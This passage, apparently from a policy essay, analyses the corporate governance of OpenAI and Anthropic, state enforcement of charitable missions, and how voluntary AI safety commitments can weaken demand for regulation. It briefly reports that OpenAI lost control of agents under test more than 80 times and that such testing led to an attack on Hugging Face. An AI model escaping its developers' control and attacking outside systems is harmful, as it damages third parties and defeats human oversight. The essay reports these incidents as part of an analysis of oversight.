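The sequence points to a weakness in the committee's design that does not depend on anyone's carelessness. The models did the damage before any release. Releases are planned, so staff prepare a file and the committee sets aside time. Tests can go wrong without warning, and at OpenAI the responders on duty decided whether to continue. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it had the authority to stop the tests. But a few part-time directors will use that authority in time only if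 somebody calls them or if they have staff inside the company who watch on their behalf.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) from early on, but its founders doubted that this was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public for how they do it. The company therefore designed a trust whose members own no part of the company and choose directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain seats in stages until it elected a majority of the board.

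The trust reached its full share of four of the seven board seats in February 2026. It has chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. All three are experienced executives of large companies, and none became known for work on AI safety.

The trust's fourth seat on Anthropic's board fell vacant in May 2026, when the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps resigned, and was still empty in early October. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. For about five months, the trust had a majority of the seats but not of the votes, because it had not filled the vacancy.

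The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national-security think tank. The economist Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the coming share sale to put the structure under increasing pressure.

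On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the shares were trading by 20 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
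| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The letters can mislead anyone who has just read about OpenAI, where Class N shares are the ones that carry control.

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders fill those seats because their single share has a majority of that vote. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how to vote the share. If they cannot form a majority, it follows the public's vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders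 for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Without that approval, the trust can be sure of only three directors, which is not a majority.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the S-1, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust stops decisions through the directors it has elected. The S-1 supports this reading, since the trust's share carries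 no vote on general matters. The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, which would give its directors a chance to object.

### Who can remove the trust

When Anthropic presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

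Three years later, much of this was still secret. loops read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October 2026 and found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders needed the trust's consent to turn its special share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The company had also not published a voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors.

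Anthropic's listing changed who can overrule its trust. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can do so together. If he reads the filing correctly, outside investors cannot do so alone, which protects the trust against shareholders who want quicker profits. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

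The people who can overrule Anthropic's trust are the ones it is supposed to check. They may well use this power responsibly. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and many employees presumably joined because they worry about AI. But employees with a stake in future profits are also among the "superstakeholders" that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on some matters and, according to Mowshowitz, could use it to help defeat the trust.

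The trust may grow stronger over time. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, but their share lapses once enough of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. To him, the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If the most dangerous decisions come within the next few years, the founders will still hold their majority.

### How the two structures do on the five tests

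| Test | OpenAI's foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it see inside the company? | Broad right to information, with an unknown record in practice | Advance notice of some actions; fuller terms unpublished before the listing |
| Can it judge what it sees? | Partly | Partly |
| Can it compel a change? | Yes on paper, directly | Yes on paper, through directors |
| Is it independent of the company's money? | Weakly | Trustees yes, but people with shares can overrule them |
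| Does it cover all developers? | No | No |

OpenAI's foundation is better placed than Anthropic's trustees to judge a model, because Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, studies the kind of model the committee reviews. One expert cannot replace a staff, however, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but it is still an odd description of a body that has the last word on releases. Anthropic's trustees know a lot about government, economics and running institutions, which helps them judge people, but they would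 need someone else's help to judge a technical claim about a model.

OpenAI's arrangement has more legal power to compel safety decisions. Its committee can halt a release itself, and its directors must disregard profit when making a safety decision. Anthropic's trust would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them, and a vacancy that lasted from May to October suggests it may not do so quickly. The directors it chooses have only the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation's board, which allow them to put safety first but don't require it.

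Neither structure has shown that it could win the kind of fight that OpenAI's board lost in 2023. Halting one release is easier to defend than dismissing a popular chief executive, since staff can go back to work on the next model, but a long halt that put the company behind its rivals might provoke a similar revolt. Suppliers would also have leverage. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, total roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, suppliers could have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

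Defenders of both bodies can reply that outsiders are looking for the wrong evidence. A good board rarely has to veto anything, because managers who expect a veto change their plans beforehand. Trustees can also raise a concern privately, and the company can fix the problem without disclosing it. When Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026, outsiders could not have told from the decision alone whether the trustees had pressed for it, approved it or simply heard about it.

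Kolter's testimony supports this reply. He said the committee caused more delays by asking questions than by formally requesting them, and without Musk's lawsuit the public might never have learned of either. A lack of public clashes therefore does not show that the committee or the trust does nothing. It is not evidence of their influence either, because quiet influence and no influence leave the same record. The trust writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the company publishes the report itself. A yearly list of the questions trustees asked and the plans that changed as a result would be better evidence, and it could leave out trade secrets. Outsiders could also learn something from resignations, or from a costly delay that management openly attributed to the overseers.

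Even a trust or committee with perfect information and complete authority has power only over its own company, and this limits how it can use that power. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models by itself, wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve itself. A trustee who shared that expectation would have a respectable reason to let a risky project go ahead, since stopping it might only give the lead to a company that has no trust.

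## Who enforces a nonprofit's mission

A charity has no owners and the people it serves usually cannot sue, so enforcing its mission falls mainly to the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, who is elected in both California and Delaware. A conscientious board may never hear from the attorney general, but if a board neglects its mission, that office has to notice and be willing to go to court. Nonprofit control therefore depends on the state for enforcement and cannot replace it, contrary to the strong form of the substitution claim.

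### Two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has primary responsibility for supervising charities, including those from other states that do business in California, and for protecting their assets.

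Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-law scholar, wrote in ProMarket that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. He also doubts that a more detailed founding contract would help, since no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or when to fire one. He would rather give outsiders the legal power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it, though he admits that such a system may be impossible to design.

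At present, people outside a nonprofit can mostly only ask the attorney general to enforce its mission. In April 2025, about 60 nonprofits and labour groups formally petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. He must respond to such a petition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), but he does not have to agree.

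OpenAI's size makes it harder to ignore than most charities. Its foundation is now the largest in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### How the 2024 plan changed

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Bonta also investigated.

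In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though no court had ordered it to. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defended its changes of structure as a way to pursue its mission against competitors that it said cared only about private gain. Jennings attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. This is plausible, since investors would presumably hesitate to put billions of dollars into a company whose structure an attorney general might challenge. The reversal is the clearest case so far of charity law changing what a frontier developer did.

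Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the revised plan still threatened to weaken the attorneys general. When the nonprofit ran the business directly, an attorney general could sue it over how it ran the business. Under the new structure, an attorney general would still supervise the nonprofit, but the nonprofit might not be able to make the company obey. Dorff and Whitmer, who had signed an open letter against the original plan, wanted the company's charter to put the mission above profit in every decision. They also wanted an independent enforcer with enough resources, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. The final agreements gave the mission absolute priority only on safety and security, and created no commission.

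### What the agreements bind OpenAI to do

The California Attorney General signed a memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October 2025, agreeing not to object to the company's restructuring in return for a list of promises (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, on largely the same conditions.

| Promise | How easily a judge could find a breach | Position |
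| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a year, one more foundation director besides the safety committee's chair stays off the company's board | Easily | Met in September 2026 |
| The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission | Easily | No report apparent by early December 2026 |
| The foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker control rights or a move out of California | Easily, once the deal is known | No known case as of September 2026 |
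| Company leaders are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a foundation committee twice a year | Easily, but only the two sides would know | Not public |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs | With difficulty | No known oversight staff as of September 2026 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | With great difficulty | Disputed |

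Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum, and both accept that the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle their disputes. Customers and campaign groups have no obvious way to sue over it. The memorandum specifies no fine or other penalty, so Bonta would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Jennings can rely on her general authority over Delaware charities.

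An order to comply works well for an overdue report or a missing director, but not for the rule that directors must ignore profit when they decide about safety, because a director who considered profit is unlikely to say so in the minutes. That rule is also part of the company's charter, which shareholders normally enforce. The foundation would be the shareholder with the best reason to sue, but most of its directors are also directors of the company and would be suing over their own conduct.

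If the foundation wanted to sell control of the company, the notice period would give Bonta three weeks to study the deal, but he would have to persuade a court to stop it. The foundation must pay for any experts he hires to review such a transaction, but not for experts on the safety of a model, where a legal office needs the most help.

Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights, so in principle he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, as Not For Private Gain notes, and a court would be far more reluctant to undo a structure that investors have paid for than to block one beforehand. So the attorneys general had most of their bargaining power before the deal closed.

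California also had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The first promise in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the preamble refers repeatedly to jobs and growth. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment to stay alongside OpenAI's commitments on safety and charitable assets. An official who worries about losing a large employer is not an entirely disinterested enforcer, although Bonta has since sued OpenAI.

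### The first year

When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, the foundation had not yet named a second director who would stay off the company's board. Soon afterwards, on 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, critics of the company accept that his appointment met the condition with several weeks to spare, but call it the bare minimum.

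In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee now has a second technical expert. But nine of the 11 directors on the full board still serve the company as well, and they can outvote the other two on anything the committee does not decide.

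The foundation has announced no oversight staff. As of September it had no chief executive either, and it had made its first full-time hires only in March. But the memorandum requires the company to provide employees and technology free of charge where the foundation reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. If the board wanted ten engineers to watch the company's tests, the company would have little ground to refuse. So if the foundation does lack oversight staff, that looks more like a choice by its own directors than obstruction by the company.

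OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by early December 2026, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no exact date, and a delay of some weeks would be a small breach. But the public could read this report, while most of OpenAI's other promises concern private meetings and unpublished contracts. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could omit this and still comply, because the memorandum requires only evidence of progress towards the mission.

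In May 2026 a coalition also asked Bonta to examine the directors' conflicts of interest and to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. Altman has personal stakes of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity. Such a deal can be fair if the terms are good and the people with a stake stay out of the decision. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders cannot check whether the deal was fair.

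### California's lawsuit of November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and did not supervise them properly. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has found, as reported in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the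 Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta may have had good reasons not to use charity law, which would require him to show that the foundation's directors failed in their duty to the mission. A nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, and he could bring the same claim against a developer with no affiliated charity. Florida's Attorney General, who does not supervise the foundation, had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's consumer law over harm to users, including minors.

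The case suggests that the memorandum has been a poor source of information. Bonta's office is entitled to regular meetings with senior people at the company and to timely information about its operations, but it still had to issue subpoenas. Bonta says OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI will have a chance to contest these allegations, but if they are even roughly right, a year of scheduled meetings did not give the state a clear view of the company's tests. The foundation, whose job is to restrain the company, is also a defendant.

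Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for a charity with $167 billion. The court could reach a higher count, for instance by counting each person OpenAI misled. Bonta is also seeking orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and the surrender of any profits from the practices he objects to. These could hurt much more than the penalties.

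### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission without an attorney general. He argued that his dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to hold his contributions for a fixed purpose. He also argued that Altman and Brockman had broken that trust and enriched themselves. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit structure undone.

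Musk had also made Bonta a party to the case, and Bonta asked the court to dismiss him (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). His office later declined to join on Musk's side because it did not see how the action served California's public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims against OpenAI. He had sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI set up its for-profit company. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

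Musk's case failed because he missed the deadline to sue, so no court has decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether the restructuring violated it. Most legal analysts expected him to lose anyway, according to the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Goldman quotes. Tallarita had doubted early on that the "founding agreement" Musk relied on was a real contract. After the verdict, Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even if Musk won an appeal, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

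Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, so he is the kind of outsider Tallarita has in mind, someone whose own ambition gives him a reason to police another organization's promises. He also illustrates the drawback, since a rival can sue to slow a company down whether or not it has neglected its mission. His suit failed as enforcement, but it put OpenAI's directors under oath and revealed their outside investments and the safety committee's two requests for a delay.

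### Firms and dangers outside charity law

Google and Meta have no charity above them, so no attorney general can hold them to a charitable mission. A purpose trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and it depends on whoever has the right to enforce its terms. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three promise to benefit humanity but resolve conflicts in favour of their finances. Of the three, charity law gives the state additional power only over OpenAI. It may also deter founders from setting up a nonprofit, because they can see that two attorneys general spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI and may decide that an ordinary corporation is less trouble.

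Where charity law applies, it protects the mission in the charity's founding documents, which may not be public safety. OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity, so its directors have to take a possible disaster seriously. But a charity that existed to put the best available AI into every school might neglect its purpose by holding a model back, and the attorney general overseeing it would have no basis in charity law for preferring caution. Even under OpenAI's mission, a director can believe that releasing a model earlier, which might bring new medicines sooner, does humanity more good than another six months of testing. If the director reached that view honestly and carefully, a court would be unlikely to overrule it, even if most of the public thought the danger too great.

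## How private rules can weaken the demand for public ones

Charity law gives the state some authority over OpenAI but none over Google or Meta. The private rules that cover most frontier developers are promises, such as the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and the safety policies they write for themselves. These promises can make AI somewhat safer and still leave the public worse off if a stronger law would otherwise have passed. Crowding out occurs when private governance weakens public regulation or the demand for it.

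Private rules can weaken the demand for public ones in three ways. Voters and officials may hear that the companies are dealing with a problem and lose interest in it. Companies may work out the least they can offer to forestall a law, and offer only that. Or the state may never build up the expertise to regulate, because private bodies are doing the work. The second takes some planning by the companies, but the other two can happen even if everybody means well.

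### Just enough to forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares politics to a market that is hard to enter. Citizens who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and put pressure on legislators. Companies can deter them by restraining themselves first, so that a law would no longer add enough to justify the effort.

Suppose a law on AI testing would bring 8 units of safety, each worth 10 to the public, and a successful campaign for it would cost the public 30. The public would come out 50 ahead. Now suppose the companies voluntarily offer 5 units, which are also worth 50 and require no campaign. The law would then add only 3 units, worth 30, which is exactly what the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. If each unit costs the companies 4, their voluntary offer costs them 20, compared with 32 under the law.

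| | Public's gain, after campaign costs | Companies' cost | Gain to everyone together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public campaigns and gets the law | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Companies promise 5 units and deliver 5 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Companies promise 5 units and deliver 2, and nobody notices | 20 | 8 | 12 |

If the companies keep their promise, crowding out does no harm in this example, because the public is as well off as it would have been with the law and the companies save 12. But the public doesn't share in the saving, because the companies offer only enough to keep people from pushing for the law.

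If the companies deliver only 2 units, the public loses 30 compared with the law. If it finds out, it can still campaign and will have lost only time. So a great deal depends on whether outsiders can count the units. If the public thought it equally likely to get 5 units or 2, it would value the promise at 35 and campaign anyway. Companies that intend to keep their word therefore have a selfish reason to let outsiders check.

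The size of the offer depends on the threat. If a scandal halved the cost of the campaign to 15, the law would be worth 65 to the public, and the companies would have to offer 6.5 units. If the campaign cost more than 80, nobody would start one and the companies could offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that firms released less where membership rose. Membership may also rise in places where customers and employees dislike pollution, so the threat of a law may not explain the whole effect. But the finding is consistent with Leung's view that companies restrain themselves partly to avoid government regulation.

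*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it and a regulator who can impose a rule, all of whom can act now or wait. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A regulator who thinks the company may yet restrain itself has a reason to wait, and meanwhile the company can carry on as before.

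When no regulator is ready to act, a company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for the activists and bad for the company. The reverse is true when a regulator is ready to act, because the company then restrains itself to head off a public rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2015) found that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one.

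Supporters of the weak form of the substitution claim rarely say that it depends on what the government would otherwise have done. A voluntary safety policy is most useful where the government would not have acted anyway, and most suspect where a law was coming. Delay may also do more harm with AI than with most pollution. A factory that pollutes for another year does roughly another year's damage, while an AI developer may have replaced its models with much more dangerous ones by then.

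### What voters, activists and officials do when companies promise

These models assume that people calculate how to respond. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how people actually respond, through experiments with voters, activists and government officials who press for environmental rules. Participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes and said how much government regulation they wanted. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

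Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The drop among activists and officials is more worrying, because they know the subject and should be harder to satisfy with a partial measure. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, so people didn't drop their support to avoid the work of a campaign, as they would in the model. Some may have thought a law would no longer add much, and others may have felt that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

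The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In a working paper from the year before, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported it only when nearly all companies took part. Both findings make sense, because a law can bind companies that refuse to promise anything and so is clearly still useful while some stay out.

By contrast, two experimental studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that telling people companies had adopted a practice could increase their support for a law requiring it. The studies covered politically contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect differed with people's politics. Such announcements might lead people to conclude that companies are already dealing with the problem, or to realise for the first time that there is something to regulate. Dana and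 Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements to help inform the public.

The two results can be reconciled because the experiments asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a public rule that was much stricter than a modest voluntary programme. Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would require what the companies were already doing. A company that sells cage-free eggs shows that a farm can stay in business without cages, which supports banning cages on all farms. But it also gives people less reason to demand that farmers let the hens outdoors. If this explanation is right, private rules make it easier to pass laws that copy them and harder to pass laws that go further. Neither experiment tested the explanation directly, and differences between the samples or the issues could also account for the results.

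Companies sometimes want regulation. Dana and Nadler mention earlier work on firms that adopt expensive measures in the hope of triggering regulation that would raise their rivals' costs. A cautious AI developer has a similar reason to support a law that binds its rivals. Dana and Nadler also cite research showing that regulators may expect more from a firm that has advertised how green it is.

### From packaging to AI models

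Some features of AI make crowding out more likely than these environmental experiments suggest. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so near-universal participation is easier to arrange than it is among thousands of food manufacturers. Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No Chinese developer signed, but xAI was the only one of the best-known American frontier developers missing, and a voter could easily have thought the whole industry had joined.

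It is also harder to tell whether an AI company has kept its promise, because outsiders cannot inspect its internal tests the way shoppers can see whether their food comes in plastic. In the example above, outsiders hear about the 5 units but cannot easily check whether they got 2.

On the other hand, an AI company's safety policy may well make readers want a law if they had never thought about the dangers it describes. AI developers publish documents about whether their next product could escape human control or help somebody make a biological weapon, while a food company that gives up plastic doesn't usually warn customers that its food might kill them. Dana and Nadler's experiments make this effect plausible, though they dealt with forestry and eggs, which are very different from biological weapons.

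The environmental experiments also measured what people said soon after they read about a company's promise. They did not track later votes, and an official who answers a questionnaire faces none of the pressure of a real bill. The results show that voluntary rules can change what people ask for, but not how many laws this has prevented, even for plastic packaging.

### The state that never learns

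Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, worries more about how private governance would affect the government than about how voters would see it. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he examines SB 813, a California bill under which state-licensed private bodies would audit developers. Developers that met these bodies' standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm from their models. Leicht expects that officials would then have less reason to follow the technology closely or keep in touch with experts, and that lawmakers would grow complacent. This would "further atrophy state capacity", whose weakness made private governance attractive in the first place.

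Leicht sets out the mechanism more fully in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, a reply to Ball's case for private governance. He starts with developers who believe their next model will change the world. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter them, because they expect that by the time it reaches court, they will be too rich and powerful for it to matter. Somebody may have to stop such a model before its release, and only a government has the authority to do that. Leicht concedes that these are edge cases, but he thinks they include many of the ways AI could go really wrong.

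A government needs to build expertise before such a model appears. No clear line separates it from the ordinary commercial models that come before it, so officials can recognise it only if they have been examining those as well. Private auditors would be doing the same work, so the country would pay for two sets of experts, which Leicht regards as inefficient but acceptable in theory.

His real concern is that the government would not pay for its set. Politicians get credit for dealing with problems that people already notice, such as scams or bad advice from chatbots. If a public agency handles these problems, it will already have staff and equipment when a far more dangerous model arrives. If private bodies handle them, the agency has to ask for money to prepare for something that has not happened yet, with little support from voters.

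Relying on private oversight would also give a legislature a reason not to improve liability law. Developers would accept such oversight because they fear unpredictable lawsuits, so the offer works only while that fear lasts. Leicht also expects governments to treat some advanced models as a security matter and remove them from private oversight. Officials would then have to supervise the most sensitive models after years of leaving the ordinary ones to private overseers.

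Leicht calls Ball's plan a strong proposal and believes in letting the market lead. He would accept private oversight as long as the state also invests seriously in its own capacity at the same time. Winter and Bullock want governments to do something similar while they wait.

His claim is a prediction, supported by reasoning and by the example of credit-rating agencies, which gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The example shows that private checkers can fail badly and that scrutiny may arrive only after the damage. It is weaker evidence that regulators had lost their skills because the agencies existed. Private rules can also build government expertise, because a state that licenses auditors needs people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and private bodies train specialists whom a government can later hire. SB 813 never tested any of this, because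 a legislative committee held the bill back.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect their models from theft. The signatories described the commitments as a stopgap that they intended to follow until regulation on the same issues came into force. This is the weak form of the substitution claim, that private rules temporarily stand in for public ones.

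The first seven companies' commitments were narrower than they seemed. They applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the products people were using. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with scores of at least 60%.

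The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. This was partly because the same commitments applied to every company, including those that largely don't build models. But Meta, which does build models, also got zero.

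These figures measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require them to publish anything. A firm with excellent security may have good reasons to keep the details private. A company with a large communications staff can also score well by describing things it would have done anyway. The scores can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do.

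That uncertainty matters for crowding out, because the public in the example could decide sensibly whether to campaign only if it knew how many units it was getting. The White House created no mechanism to check on the companies, and more than two years later a careful outside team still could not establish whether they had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what would count as fulfilment, and a public report from each company after, say, six months, neither of which would require a new law.

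### A safety policy that its author can rewrite

A company's own safety policy can be far more detailed than a pledge to a president. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. But OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes, as it did in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, which no longer include persuasion. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards,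 as long as the overall level of risk does not rise.

That clause makes OpenAI's safety policy depend partly on what its competitors do. A company that fears losing the market to a careless rival will want permission to respond, and the condition about overall risk limits how far it may go. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition is met. A law that bound both companies would remove the reason for the clause.

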